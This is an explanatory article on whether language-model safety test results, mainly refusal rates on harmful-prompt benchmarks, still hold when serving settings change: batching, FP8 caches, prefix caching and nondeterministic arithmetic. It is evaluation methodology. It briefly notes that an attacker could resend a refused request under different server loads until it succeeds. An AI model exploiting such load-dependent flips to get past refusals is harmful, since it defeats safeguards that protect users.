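# Whether Safety Evaluation Results Transfer Across Deployment Configurations

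## What changes between a safety test and the deployed service?

In a safety evaluation of a language model, evaluators send the model a fixed list of prompts and label each answer as safe or unsafe. Developers run these tests before release. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls this step release gating, in which evaluation software scores a candidate version and developers use the scores as evidence when deciding whether to promote it to production.

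After a safety test, the company that serves the model may run it on different graphics processors (GPUs), store the model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, and handle dozens of people's requests at once. Engineers usually make these choices for speed and cost. They are part of the configuration, the full set of choices under which a model runs: its weights (the learned numbers that define it), precision, software, hardware, batch and context limits, and sampling settings. A serving factor is one such choice or condition that can vary while the weights stay the same.

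### What the tests measure

The basic measurement is the refusal rate on harmful requests, the share of prompts asking for malware or bomb instructions, say, that the model declines. A model that declined everything would score perfectly and be useless, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Some studies fold the results into a single figure, the share of prompts whose answers earn a safe label. Four public prompt sets cover most of this ground:

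- Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that combine text with an image.
- Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, listed 100 misuse behaviours in ten categories and matched each with a harmless request on the same topic.
- Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, all with answers that a grader can check against facts.
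- Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as questions about killing weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe ones as contrasts.

The first three sets serve mainly to test jailbreaks, prompts that someone has crafted to get past a model's refusals. The usual score there is the attack success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues define for a behaviour *y* as

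ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

where x_1 to x_N are the test prompts, f_T(x_i) is the model's answer cut off after T tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. T looks like a technicality. Yet on the phrase-matching scores that earlier papers had used, changing T alone moved the success rate by up to 30%, which is why HarmBench fixes it at 512. So even before anyone deploys anything, one setting that has nothing to do with the model's training can change its safety score.

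The classifier matters at least as much. Chao and colleagues compared six classifiers, which they call judges, on 300 answers, using the majority vote of three experts as the truth. A rule that searches for stock phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and the language model Llama-3-70B agreed 90.7% of the time. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained for this kind of labelling, missed 60.9% of the harmful answers. An evaluator who changes the judge and the serving setup together cannot tell which one changed the score.

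Labels also hide gradations. XSTest separates full refusal from partial refusal, in which a model declines and then answers anyway, and a study with only two labels has to put those mixed answers somewhere. Souly and colleagues go further and rate how useful the answer would be to an attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 1 or 0, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but contains nothing useful scores zero, the same as a refusal. On this scale, a serving change could raise or lower the danger of an answer without changing whether the model refuses.

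### One request on its way through a server

Suppose someone types a question into a chatbot that runs on vLLM, an open-source serving program that Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how the code handled such a request in August 2025. If several copies of the engine are running, a load balancer picks the least busy one, counting each waiting request as four running ones. The engine then puts the request, now split into tokens, in a waiting queue.

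When its turn comes, the request enters prefill, where the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and computes the probabilities for the first token of the answer. It also computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which give later tokens access to that token's content. The server stores these vectors in the KV cache so the model does not have to recompute them. The model then enters decode, where it produces the answer one token at a time. Each step uses the newest token and the stored keys and values of all the tokens before it.

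Context length is the total number of tokens in the prompt, any earlier conversation, and the answer so far. It grows with every decode step, and so does the cache. For OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, Kwon and colleagues report that the cache takes 800 kilobytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a request of 2,048 tokens. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, the weights of a model that size take roughly 65% of the space and the cache close to 30%. The space left for the cache limits how many requests the GPU can hold.

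Operators want to hold many requests at once because each decode step has to read all the weights from memory, even to produce one token for one user. Requests processed in the same step share that read. The batch size is the number of requests processed together in a step. Under continuous batching, the server re-forms the batch after every step, removing finished requests and adding waiting ones. A request may therefore be processed alone at first, then alongside thirty others, and finally in a batch of five. In the version Gordic describes, the same step can also mix one user's prefill with other users' decoding.

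Concurrency is the number of requests the server has in progress at once. Higher concurrency pushes batch size up, but the two can differ because some requests may be waiting for memory or for their turn. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tests the effect of batch size separately from the effect of which requests share the batch, and a result about one does not establish the other.

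At each step, the server uses the model's scores for possible next tokens to choose one. Temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the server always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make lower-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. HarmBench assumes greedy decoding, and Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make answers deterministic. Depending on the server, answers can still vary at this setting because the rounding of intermediate results can change with the batch.

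Two shortcuts can change how the server computes an answer. Prefix caching reuses the stored keys and values when several requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions to the model. vLLM enables it by default and matches text in whole blocks, normally of 16 tokens. When a tester sends a long prompt a second time, the server may therefore reuse what it computed the first time. Speculative decoding uses a faster method to guess several tokens ahead, and the full model checks the guesses in a single pass. Gordic explains that the standard rule for accepting guesses leaves the probability distribution of answers unchanged. This does not guarantee that a given request will receive the same answer with the shortcut on as with it off.

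Precision is the number of bits the server uses to store and multiply numbers. An operator can quantize the weights, meaning store them in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, or do the same to the KV cache. Quantizing the weights produces a new model file, while compressing the cache leaves the weights unchanged. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the company serves Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot. Cloudflare stores the cache in 8-bit numbers (FP8) during decode, which doubles the context that fits in memory from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. With a 16-bit cache, the server could admit at most 32 concurrent requests. With the 8-bit cache, it reached 64, and its output was about 41% above the 16-bit peak.

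Cloudflare runs prefill on separate machines and keeps the cache there at 16 bits, so a single request is processed at both precisions. The compression also changed how many requests can run together, so two serving factors changed at once. Cloudflare compared the two caches on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and on whether the model's calls to outside tools were valid, and found them indistinguishable. These results are decent evidence that the model stayed as capable, but the published results include no refusal test, so it remains unclear whether the model still declines the same requests.

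### Limits, conditions and who controls them

Most serving programs let the operator cap batch size and context length, but a test may run below those caps. vLLM's *Engine Arguments* describes one such setting as the maximum number of sequences per iteration. If a tester sets it to 64 but waits for each answer before sending the next prompt, every prompt runs in a batch of one. A reader who sees the maximum of 64 in the test record could mistake the result for evidence about a busy server.

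A server's maximum context length also doesn't show how much context a test used. A 50-token question to a server with a 128,000-token maximum is a short-context test. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* recommends setting a maximum to prevent memory problems. According to vLLM's documentation, this limit covers the prompt and answer together. The operator can also let vLLM pick the largest value that fits in the GPU's memory, so the same command may give different limits on different hardware.

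| Serving factor | Who or what determines it | What the operator can fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| KV-cache precision | The operator | The number format |
| Speculative decoding | The operator | Whether it runs, and by which method |
| Temperature | The request, or the operator's default | The default value |
| Prefix caching | The operator, then earlier traffic | Whether it runs; traffic determines whether a match exists |
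| Concurrency | Traffic | At most a cap on admissions |
| Batch size | Traffic and free memory | The maximum per step |
| Context length | The user's input and the length of the answer | The maximum for prompt and answer |

An evaluator with a full record of the operator's choices can copy them exactly. Traffic and user input are harder to reproduce because they vary from minute to minute, so a test can at best cover a range of them.

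The operator's choices are not always deliberate, or easy to see from outside. By default, vLLM loads sampling settings from files that come with the model. If those files set a maximum answer length, it limits every request on the server. A test that explicitly sets the temperature to zero can differ from a service that runs on defaults, even if nobody intended the difference. The model's name doesn't reliably show what is running either. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantized copy often has the same name as the original but produces different numbers.

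### What it means for a result to transfer

An evaluator obtains a safety result in configuration A, with a particular model, prompt set and judge, and someone wants to rely on it in configuration B, which has the same prompts and judge but differs in one or more serving factors. Does the result hold in B, and to within what margin? For a live service, B is a range of conditions, and the effect of changing one factor may depend on the level of another.

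The same weights can produce different safety results in different configurations. Röttger and colleagues ran Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on their 250 safe prompts with and without its original system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. The model fully refused 38% of the prompts with that text and 14% without it. The effect is large, but its cause is unsurprising, since the model was reading different words. Batch size and cache precision don't change the words, so they can affect refusals only through the arithmetic, and there is no reason to expect an effect of similar size. Kadadekar complains that evaluators seldom check for one and instead take a refusal measured on a single request as evidence about the same prompt in a served batch.

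A safety result can transfer from configuration A to configuration B in two ways, and which one matters depends on what someone wants to rely on. Average-level transfer means the overall rate is the same in B as in A, within the margin, while prompt-level transfer means each prompt gets the same outcome in both. To study prompt-level transfer, a researcher compares matched pairs, each consisting of the answers to one prompt under the two configurations. If the two answers receive different labels, the pair is discordant and the prompt has flipped.

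Take 1,000 harmful prompts of which the model refuses 900 in configuration A. In configuration B it answers 20 of the requests that it had refused and refuses 20 that it had answered. The refusal rate is 90% both times, so the average transfers perfectly, although 40 prompts have flipped and 20 harmful requests that failed in the test now succeed. With *s* flips towards refusal and *u* flips towards compliance among *n* pairs,

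change in refusal rate = (s − u) / n

flip rate = (s + u) / n

and the first can be zero however large the second is. If no prompt flips, on the other hand, the average cannot move, so prompt-level transfer guarantees average-level transfer but not the other way round.

Real flips run in both directions. Kadadekar pooled batch tests on 15 models and counted 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The average shows only the net change of 78 additional refusals, which makes batching look mildly protective and hides the 81 flips to compliance.

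A developer who publishes a refusal rate needs only the average to stay the same between the test and the deployed service. A company with a list of requests that its service must never fulfil needs the result for every prompt on the list to transfer, and an investigator who wants to reproduce a harmful answer that a user reported needs the same for that prompt. Prompt-level transfer also matters if an attacker can resend a request at different hours until the server load is one at which the model answers. At temperatures above zero, the model can refuse a prompt one minute and answer it the next even if nothing has changed. Prompt-level transfer then means that each prompt keeps its probability of refusal, which evaluators have to estimate by sampling every prompt repeatedly.

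## How can batch size and server load change a model's answer?

Even at temperature zero, a live server often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to rounding. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order.

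### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the result, and neither result is exact. Bf16, a common 16-bit format for language models, has similar precision, with eight binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up in ordinary Python each time, and got 102 different totals.

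A language model adds up long rows of numbers at every layer. GPU routines called kernels divide this work among many small processors, or cores. A large batch has enough rows for each core to add whole rows on its own. With a small batch, that approach would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and then combines their partial sums. This saves time but changes the order in which the numbers are added. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this can happen in matrix multiplication, attention, and a rescaling step called RMSNorm.

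A server that processes exactly the same requests in exactly the same batches produces the same bits each time. Engineers used to blame the variation on GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order and having their results added as they arrive, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, the computation that produces a token normally contains no step that works that way. The variation looks random to a user only because the user can't see or control what everyone else is sending. Safety evaluators benefit from this because a test can fix the batch or vary it on purpose.

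The changed total then alters the logits, the scores the model computes for every possible next token. Usually the top token stays the same. If rounding moves each logit by at most ε, the top token can lose its place only if its lead over the runner-up is 2ε or less, because in the worst case the leader falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove this bound and test its equivalent for probabilities on 180 small text classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as positive and negative. In 32-bit numbers, changing the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bf16 it flipped 375, and they clustered where the two leading categories were almost tied. The flip rate was 30.6% where the top two logits were within 0.01 of each other, and 0.18% where they were at least 0.25 apart.

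A classifier makes one decision, but a chatbot generates an answer token by token, with each token becoming input for the next, so one changed token alters everything the model computes afterwards. Kasa and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, write 128 tokens from each of three prompts, once alone and once in a batch of 32. In bf16, all three pairs of answers diverged within 14 tokens, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. In 32-bit precision, none diverged. Three prompts are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that an error too small to change a classification can change most of an answer.

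### Which prompts are exposed?

A refusal usually shows in the first words of an answer. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a logit of 14.2 and "Sure" a logit of 9.1. A rounding error of a few hundredths can't reverse that order. But if the logits are 11.52 and 11.50, the batch can determine which word comes out, and the rest of the answer continues from that word. So the batch can change a refusal into compliance, or the reverse, when the two score almost the same. On a safety test, this probably happens more with ambiguous requests and half-successful jailbreaks than with blatant requests that the model refuses by a wide margin.

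The margin between the top two candidates for the first token is only a rough guide to how easily an answer will change. In the GPT-2 test, the prompt with the smallest first-token margin was the last of the three to diverge, at step 14. An answer can also depend on a later near-tie, for instance when a model has begun to comply and either adds a refusal or carries on. To find fragile prompts in advance, an evaluator would need to check the margins along the whole answer.

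Batch size matters when it changes the order in which the kernel adds numbers. Two large batches may share an order that a smaller one does not, so the number of flips shouldn't be expected to rise steadily with batch size. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, alone and in several kinds of batch. The answer from a batch of 8 diverged from the lone answer at token 58, while the answers from batches of 32 and 128 matched it. When Verma repeated the sweep five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer throughout. The original result therefore illustrates what can happen, and the repeats show the risk of drawing conclusions from one run.

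### When the content of other requests matters

In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the other requests in a batch affect a model's answer only through their number and length, not their content, because no operation mixes one request's numbers into another's. Kasa and colleagues tested this by changing the other texts in a batch while keeping the batch shape fixed. In 1,080 such comparisons on a GPU, the output for the text they were tracking stayed identical to the last bit.

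Some compression schemes break this separation. An 8-bit integer format stores each number as a whole number of steps, and the server must choose the step size. Suppose it divides the largest value in the batch by 127. If that value is 12.7, the step is 0.1, and a value of 0.34 becomes three steps, or 0.3. If another person's request is added to the batch and produces a value of 25.4, the step doubles to 0.2. The same 0.34 then becomes two steps, or 0.4, so the other person's text has changed a number used to compute the first request's answer.

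Kasa and colleagues measured the effect on a CPU, using classifiers they had trained on the GPT-2 design. Swapping only the other inputs in the batch changed the label in 8 of 384 comparisons (2.08%) at a batch size of 8, 10 of 384 (2.60%) at 64, and 14 of 384 (3.65%) at 256. The rise with batch size rests on six extra changed labels, so it is suggestive at most. The evidence that the other inputs caused these changes is much stronger, because the same swaps changed nothing when the step size was fixed in advance. In classifiers of another design, BERT, at most one label in 192 comparisons changed under any single condition.

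These were small classifiers, and the result applies only to servers that compute one step size for the whole batch. If the server computes a separate step size for each request, the other requests in the batch cannot change the answer in this way. An operator who uses 8-bit integers therefore needs to know which method the software uses.

Batching can also change an answer in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some designs cap the number of tokens that an expert accepts from a batch, so if one request's tokens fill an expert, another request's tokens may not reach it. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that one request's computation can then affect another's, which cannot happen in a model without such layers. The paper also describes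 how an attacker can use the dropped tokens to learn about other users' prompts.

How many tokens go unprocessed depends on the model's design. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that when each expert picked its own tokens, about 15% commonly went unprocessed with 16 to 32 experts, and above 40 to 50% in some layers with hundreds of experts. These rates come from research models and may not resemble those of any commercial service. Many servers don't cap the number of tokens each expert processes. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes adding a cap at serving time, so that an overloaded expert doesn't delay the rest, and compares several rules for choosing which tokens to discard. Discarding the lowest-scoring tokens makes the outcome independent of the order of requests within the batch, but it still depends on what the other requests contain, because a higher-scoring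 token from another request can take an expert's last place.

A mixture-of-experts model without a cap is still subject to the rounding effect, perhaps more so, because a tiny change in the router's scores could send a token to a different expert. Verma's repeated sweeps are loosely consistent with this. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, gave two distinct answers to the test prompt, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave 3.8 on average. But Qwen3-14B, which has no experts, also gave two. The models also differ in size and family, and Verma did not log which experts handled the tokens. To test whether neighbours can change a refusal in a capped model, a researcher would have to hold the batch size fixed, vary the neighbours' text, and label the answers for safety.

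### Long contexts leave room for fewer requests

Context length and concurrency draw on the same memory. The KV cache of a conventional model needs roughly

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Verma loaded Qwen3-14B on an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and let vLLM use 85% of it. The program reported room for 245,088 tokens. Dividing by the length of each request gives the number of requests that fit at once:

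| Tokens in each active request | Requests that fit in 245,088 tokens |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 119 |
| 8,192 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 14 |
| 32,768 | 7 |

Verma measured the pool and calculated the limits but did not run the 120th short request or the eighth long one. Depending on the software, the server might make the extra request wait, reject it, or evict another request from the cache and recompute that one later.

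The calculation matters when testing whether long contexts weaken refusals. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests at a time, first with short prompts and then with prompts of 32,768 tokens. The tester will record a concurrency of 100 for both runs, although the GPU can hold at most seven of the long requests at once. If the refusal rate falls, the tester can't tell whether the longer text or the smaller batch caused it. Running both lengths with seven or fewer requests at a time would separate the two effects. Changing the cache precision can confuse the comparison in the same way, because an 8-bit cache lets the GPU hold more requests at once, as Cloudflare's did.

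The length of other users' prompts can also affect how a server processes a prompt. Under chunked prefill, a server processes prompts in batches with a fixed token budget and splits a prompt that doesn't fit. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a budget of 8,192. The first prompt fits whole and leaves 2,192 tokens, so the server splits the second prompt after its 2,192nd token. If the first prompt were 5,000 tokens long, the split would come 1,000 tokens later, and the kernel would group its sums differently even though the second prompt's text was the same.

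### How much changes when nothing has changed?

Answers vary from run to run even when the configuration stays the same, so a count of flips means little without knowing this background rate, called the noise floor. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured the noise floor in two ways and then tested nine common serving changes against it.

Rane, an independent researcher, ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in vLLM on one consumer GPU at temperature zero. The model answered 3,380 questions from five public benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and software graded each answer right or wrong. Rane ran the reference configuration five times, restarting the program each time and shuffling the order of the requests in two of the runs. Rane then tested each of the nine changes in one run and compared it with the three unshuffled runs. In this study, a flip is a question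 whose grade changes between two runs.

With perfect arithmetic, seven of the changes would leave every greedy answer the same. These include prefix caching, smaller prefill chunks, speculative decoding, lowering the maximum number of concurrent sequences from 128 to 16, and turning off CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU instructions that the server replays to save time. The other two changes store the KV cache or the weights in 8-bit floating point (FP8), which discards information by design.

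| Change from the reference configuration | Flips, default kernels | Flips, batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| None, program restarted | 1.38% | 0% |
| None, requests reordered | 1.72% | 0% |
| At most 16 sequences at once | 1.47% | 0% |
| Prefill in 512-token chunks | 1.60% | 0% |
| Prefix caching | 1.62% | 0% |
| Speculative decoding, three methods | 1.63% to 1.78% | 0% |
| CUDA graphs off | 1.77% | 0% |
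| FP8 KV cache | 3.36% | 3.91% |
| FP8 weights | 3.38% | 3.43% |

With default kernels, a restart alone changed the wording of 24.56% of answers and the grade of 1.38%. Reordering the requests raised these figures to 29.00% and 1.72%. The seven exact changes flipped between 1.47% and 1.78% of grades, about as many as reordering did. Under Rane's preregistered rule, three of the seven counted as causing flips because they exceeded the restart floor. But the two reordered runs also counted as causing flips under that rule, though their configuration had not changed. The reordering floor is therefore the fair comparison, since requests on a live server never arrive in a fixed order.

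The FP8 cache flipped 1.65 percentage points more grades than reordering did, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 1.19 points. Yet every configuration's average accuracy stayed within one point of the reference model's 85.94%. Against one of the reference runs, the FP8 cache turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong, so the changes nearly cancelled out. This is the gap between average-level and prompt-level transfer, measured here in correctness rather than refusal.

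Rane then repeated everything with batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that compute a request in the same way whatever else is in its batch. The seven exact changes, the restarts and the reordered runs now all reproduced the reference answer token for token on all 3,380 questions. The FP8 cache still flipped 3.91% of grades. This is strong evidence that the exact changes had flipped answers only by changing the order of addition, while the FP8 cache flips them by losing precision.

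Rane graded correctness, not safety, so the 3.36% figure doesn't estimate how many refusals an FP8 cache would flip. The flip rates did vary by task, however. On long mathematical derivations, where every token is another chance to diverge, the exact changes flipped between 4.53% and 6.53% of grades. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, they flipped at most 0.41%, while the FP8 cache flipped 2.63%. If refusals behave like short answers because the first few words settle them, batch effects on safety should be rare, and cache precision is more likely to cause problems. This is a guess based on a different task, and only tests that label refusals can confirm it.

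The floor differs between set-ups, so an evaluator has to measure it on the system being tested. Verma reran Qwen3-8B on 256 school mathematics problems without changing anything and found different wording in only 0.86% of answers, while Rane found it in 24.56%. The two studies differed in model, hardware, software version and answer length. Rane's GPU was also short of memory, and the server evicted and recomputed requests about 1,947 times in each reference run.

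### Why one pair of runs is not enough

Rane turned the comparison into an acceptance gate, a program that decides whether an operator may adopt a serving change. It computes, for each question, the share of reference runs whose grade differs from the candidate's, averages these shares to get the flip rate, and subtracts the floor:

excess = candidate's flip rate − average flip rate between reference runs

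The change passes if the upper end of the excess's confidence interval is at most 0.5 percentage points, fails if the lower end is above 0.5, and is otherwise inconclusive. The change in accuracy must also stay within one point. The gate correctly failed both FP8 configurations. Of the seven exact changes, it passed two and found the other five inconclusive.

To check for false alarms, Rane treated each of the three restarts in turn as a new configuration, with the other two as the reference. All three had the same configuration, so the gate should not have failed any of them, but it failed the second.

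The mistake occurred only because the pair of runs left to set the floor happened to be the pair that differed least. Runs 1 and 3 differed on 25 questions and runs 1 and 2 on 62, and the overall floor of 1.38% implies about 53 for runs 2 and 3. When run 2 was the candidate, it differed from the other two on about 57.5 questions on average, or 1.70%. Runs 1 and 3 set the floor at 25 questions, or 0.74%, so the excess was 0.96 points, well above the tolerance. The confidence interval did not account for this because resampling the questions doesn't measure how much the floor would change with a different pair of runs.

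Rane recommends at least three reference runs, some of them with the requests reordered. Three is still few, and Rane says more would narrow the intervals. With batch-invariant kernels, the floor is exactly zero, so a single pair of runs is enough to attribute every flip to the change. In that mode, the gate passed all the unchanged configurations and all seven exact changes, and failed only the two FP8 ones.

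### What batch-invariant kernels guarantee, and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel always adds the numbers for a request in the same order, no matter how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab picks one way of splitting the work that is tolerably fast at every batch size and uses it throughout, instead of switching to whichever is fastest for the current batch. For attention, LMSYS fixes the size of the pieces the kernel divides the cache into, and makes the server split long prompts only at multiples of that size.

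vLLM's *Batch Invariance* promises that a model's output will be deterministic and will not depend on the batch size or the order of requests. The feature is in beta. It needs fairly recent GPUs, and vLLM lists the models on which its developers have verified it, among them large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The promise also extends to temperatures above zero if each request carries a fixed random seed. LMSYS, which develops the rival serving program SGLang, tested its own version by running prompts 50 times in varying batches. One prompt produced 18 different answers in normal mode, and every prompt produced exactly one in deterministic mode.

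The mode slows the model, and estimates of how much vary widely. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34.35% in September 2025 and gave a figure of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. Kasa and colleagues found almost no slowdown for a single request, but large batches took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as usual. In Rane's later version of vLLM, the model ran only about 4% slower, though other jobs were using the same GPU and Rane calls the figure indicative. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, so commercial services may not have it switched on.

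Batch-invariant kernels can give different results from the default kernels. When Kasa and colleagues switched from one to the other at a fixed batch size in bf16, 2 of 64 labels changed for the GPT-2 classifier. If a tester uses batch-invariant kernels but the deployed service does not, the test covers a different configuration. The results carry over across batch sizes only if the service uses the same kernels.

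The guarantee also covers only changes in batch size and request order, not changes in precision, as the FP8 results show. Fixing the order of addition would not stop other requests in the batch from influencing an answer through a shared 8-bit step size or a full expert, because these change the numbers themselves. When a large model runs across several GPUs, the GPUs must add their partial results together, and the order of that addition must be fixed too. In 2025, LMSYS could guarantee repeatable answers on no more than two GPUs. vLLM now fixes the order of addition across GPUs, except for data of certain sizes, which none of its verified models use.

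The guarantee from batch-invariant kernels also doesn't cover changes in software or hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can change greedy answers, as batch size can. Verma switched between FlashAttention and FlashInfer, two attention kernels that implement the same formula, and the wording changed on 39% to 55% of prompts across three model families. An operator who upgrades the serving software or moves to a new GPU would therefore need to compare the answers again.

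## How does a factorial design tell a model-family effect from a serving interaction?

Suppose one test finds that an FP8 cache leaves refusals unchanged, and another finds that it weakens them. The tests may have used different models, or the same model on a quiet server and a busy one. If the model explains the difference, an operator can test each model once and rely on the result at any level of traffic. If traffic explains it, the operator can't rely on a result from a quiet server when the server is busy.

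A factorial design separates these explanations by varying the model and the serving conditions in combination. For each combination, the researcher measures the effect of the change in question. *Technical Report 152 (v1, local pilot)*, a small study of FP8 caches from May 2026, computes it as the share of safe answers with the FP8 cache minus the share with the 16-bit cache, once for each serving state. With the model *m* written in as well, the quantity is

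Δ(m, s) = safe rate of m in state s with the change − safe rate of m in state s without it

A serving state is a combination of settings for all the serving factors except the one under test, such as a batch size of 32 with prefix caching off and a temperature of zero. If a model answers safely 95% of the time with the 16-bit cache and 92% with the FP8 cache, Δ is −3 percentage points.

The subtraction removes anything that affects both sides equally. Family B may be less safe than family A, and large batches may lower safety, but Δ stays the same if these differences are equal with either cache. They are main effects of family and batch size, meaning the average difference in the safe rate when that one factor changes. They matter to someone choosing a model or a batch limit, but they don't show whether a test of the cache transfers. The main effect of the cache is the average of Δ over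 all the models and states.

Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. With two families, A and B, and batch sizes of 1 and 32, the interactions that involve the cache are

cache × family = ½[Δ(B,1) + Δ(B,32)] − ½[Δ(A,1) + Δ(A,32)]

cache × batch = ½[Δ(A,32) + Δ(B,32)] − ½[Δ(A,1) + Δ(B,1)]

cache × family × batch = [Δ(B,32) − Δ(B,1)] − [Δ(A,32) − Δ(A,1)]

The last is a three-way interaction, which is zero if raising the batch size from 1 to 32 shifts Δ equally in both families.

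An effect confined to one model family is also an interaction, between the change and the family. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness score of Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based models. Researchers distinguish such effects from serving interactions because an operator chooses the model, while batch size depends on traffic.

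### Three patterns that an average can hide

In each row of the invented results below, an FP8 cache raises the rate of unsafe answers by 3 points in at least one condition. The rows differ only in which conditions show the increase. All figures are in percentage points.

| Where unsafe answers rise | Δ(A,1) | Δ(A,32) | Δ(B,1) | Δ(B,32) | Average Δ | Cache × family | Cache × batch | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
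| In B, at both batch sizes | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| In both families, at batch 32 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| In B, at batch 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

The top two rows have the same average, an extra 1.5 unsafe answers per hundred, but call for different decisions. If only family B is affected, an operator running family A can ignore the problem, and an operator running B will find it in any test. If both families are affected at batch 32, every operator has the problem whenever the server is busy. A tester who sends one prompt at a time would find the problem in the top row and miss it in the other two.

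In the bottom row, family B loses nothing at batch 1 and 3 points at batch 32, but a reader who saw only the cache × family figure of −1.5 might conclude that it loses 1.5 points more than A at both batch sizes. When the three-way interaction is large, the only safe summary is the full set of Δ values. Telling all three patterns apart takes at least eight configurations, because each of the two families has to be run at two batch sizes, with and without the FP8 cache.

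### Choosing which configurations to run

The simplest plan is to vary one factor at a time. The tester measures a baseline, switches to an FP8 cache and measures again, then returns to the 16-bit cache and raises the batch size. Even if safety holds up in both tests, they don't show that the two changes are safe together, because the tester has never run the FP8 cache at the larger batch size. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, an earlier synthesis from the same research programme as the pilot, adds together the safety losses measured separately for quantization and concurrency. It acknowledges that no factorial experiment had checked whether the two losses are independent.

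A full factorial design runs every combination of the factors' settings, which is often feasible with two or three factors. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) crosses two factors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) crosses six models with four safety benchmarks and four ways of calling the model. One way calls the model directly, and the other three use scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. Every test case went through every combination, which produced 62,808 answers before exclusions.

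The number of combinations multiplies with each new factor. The pilot set out to vary five:

- cache precision, 16-bit or FP8
- batch size, at 1, 8 or 32
- prefix caching, on or off
- speculative decoding, on or off
- temperature, at 0, 0.7 or 1.0

A full crossing has 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 configurations for each model. With three models and 100 prompts from each of four prompt sets, that comes to 86,400 answers.

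Fractional factorials cut the cost by running a chosen subset, and in exchange some effects become impossible to tell apart. Take three factors with two levels each: cache precision, batch size and prefix caching. There are eight combinations, and a tester runs only these four:

| Cache | Batch size | Prefix caching | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | On | 95% |
| FP8 | 1 | Off | 95% |
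| 16-bit | 32 | Off | 95% |
| FP8 | 32 | On | 92% |

One explanation is that prefix caching has no effect and the FP8 cache lowers the safety rate by 3 points, but only at batch 32. Another is that the three changes don't interact, and each lowers the safety rate by 1.5 points from an untested baseline (16-bit, batch 1, prefix caching off) of 96.5%. Both explanations fit these four numbers exactly, and testing more prompts would not help choose between them. In this subset, the main effect of prefix caching and the interaction between cache precision and batch size are aliases, meaning that the same comparison of the four results estimates both.

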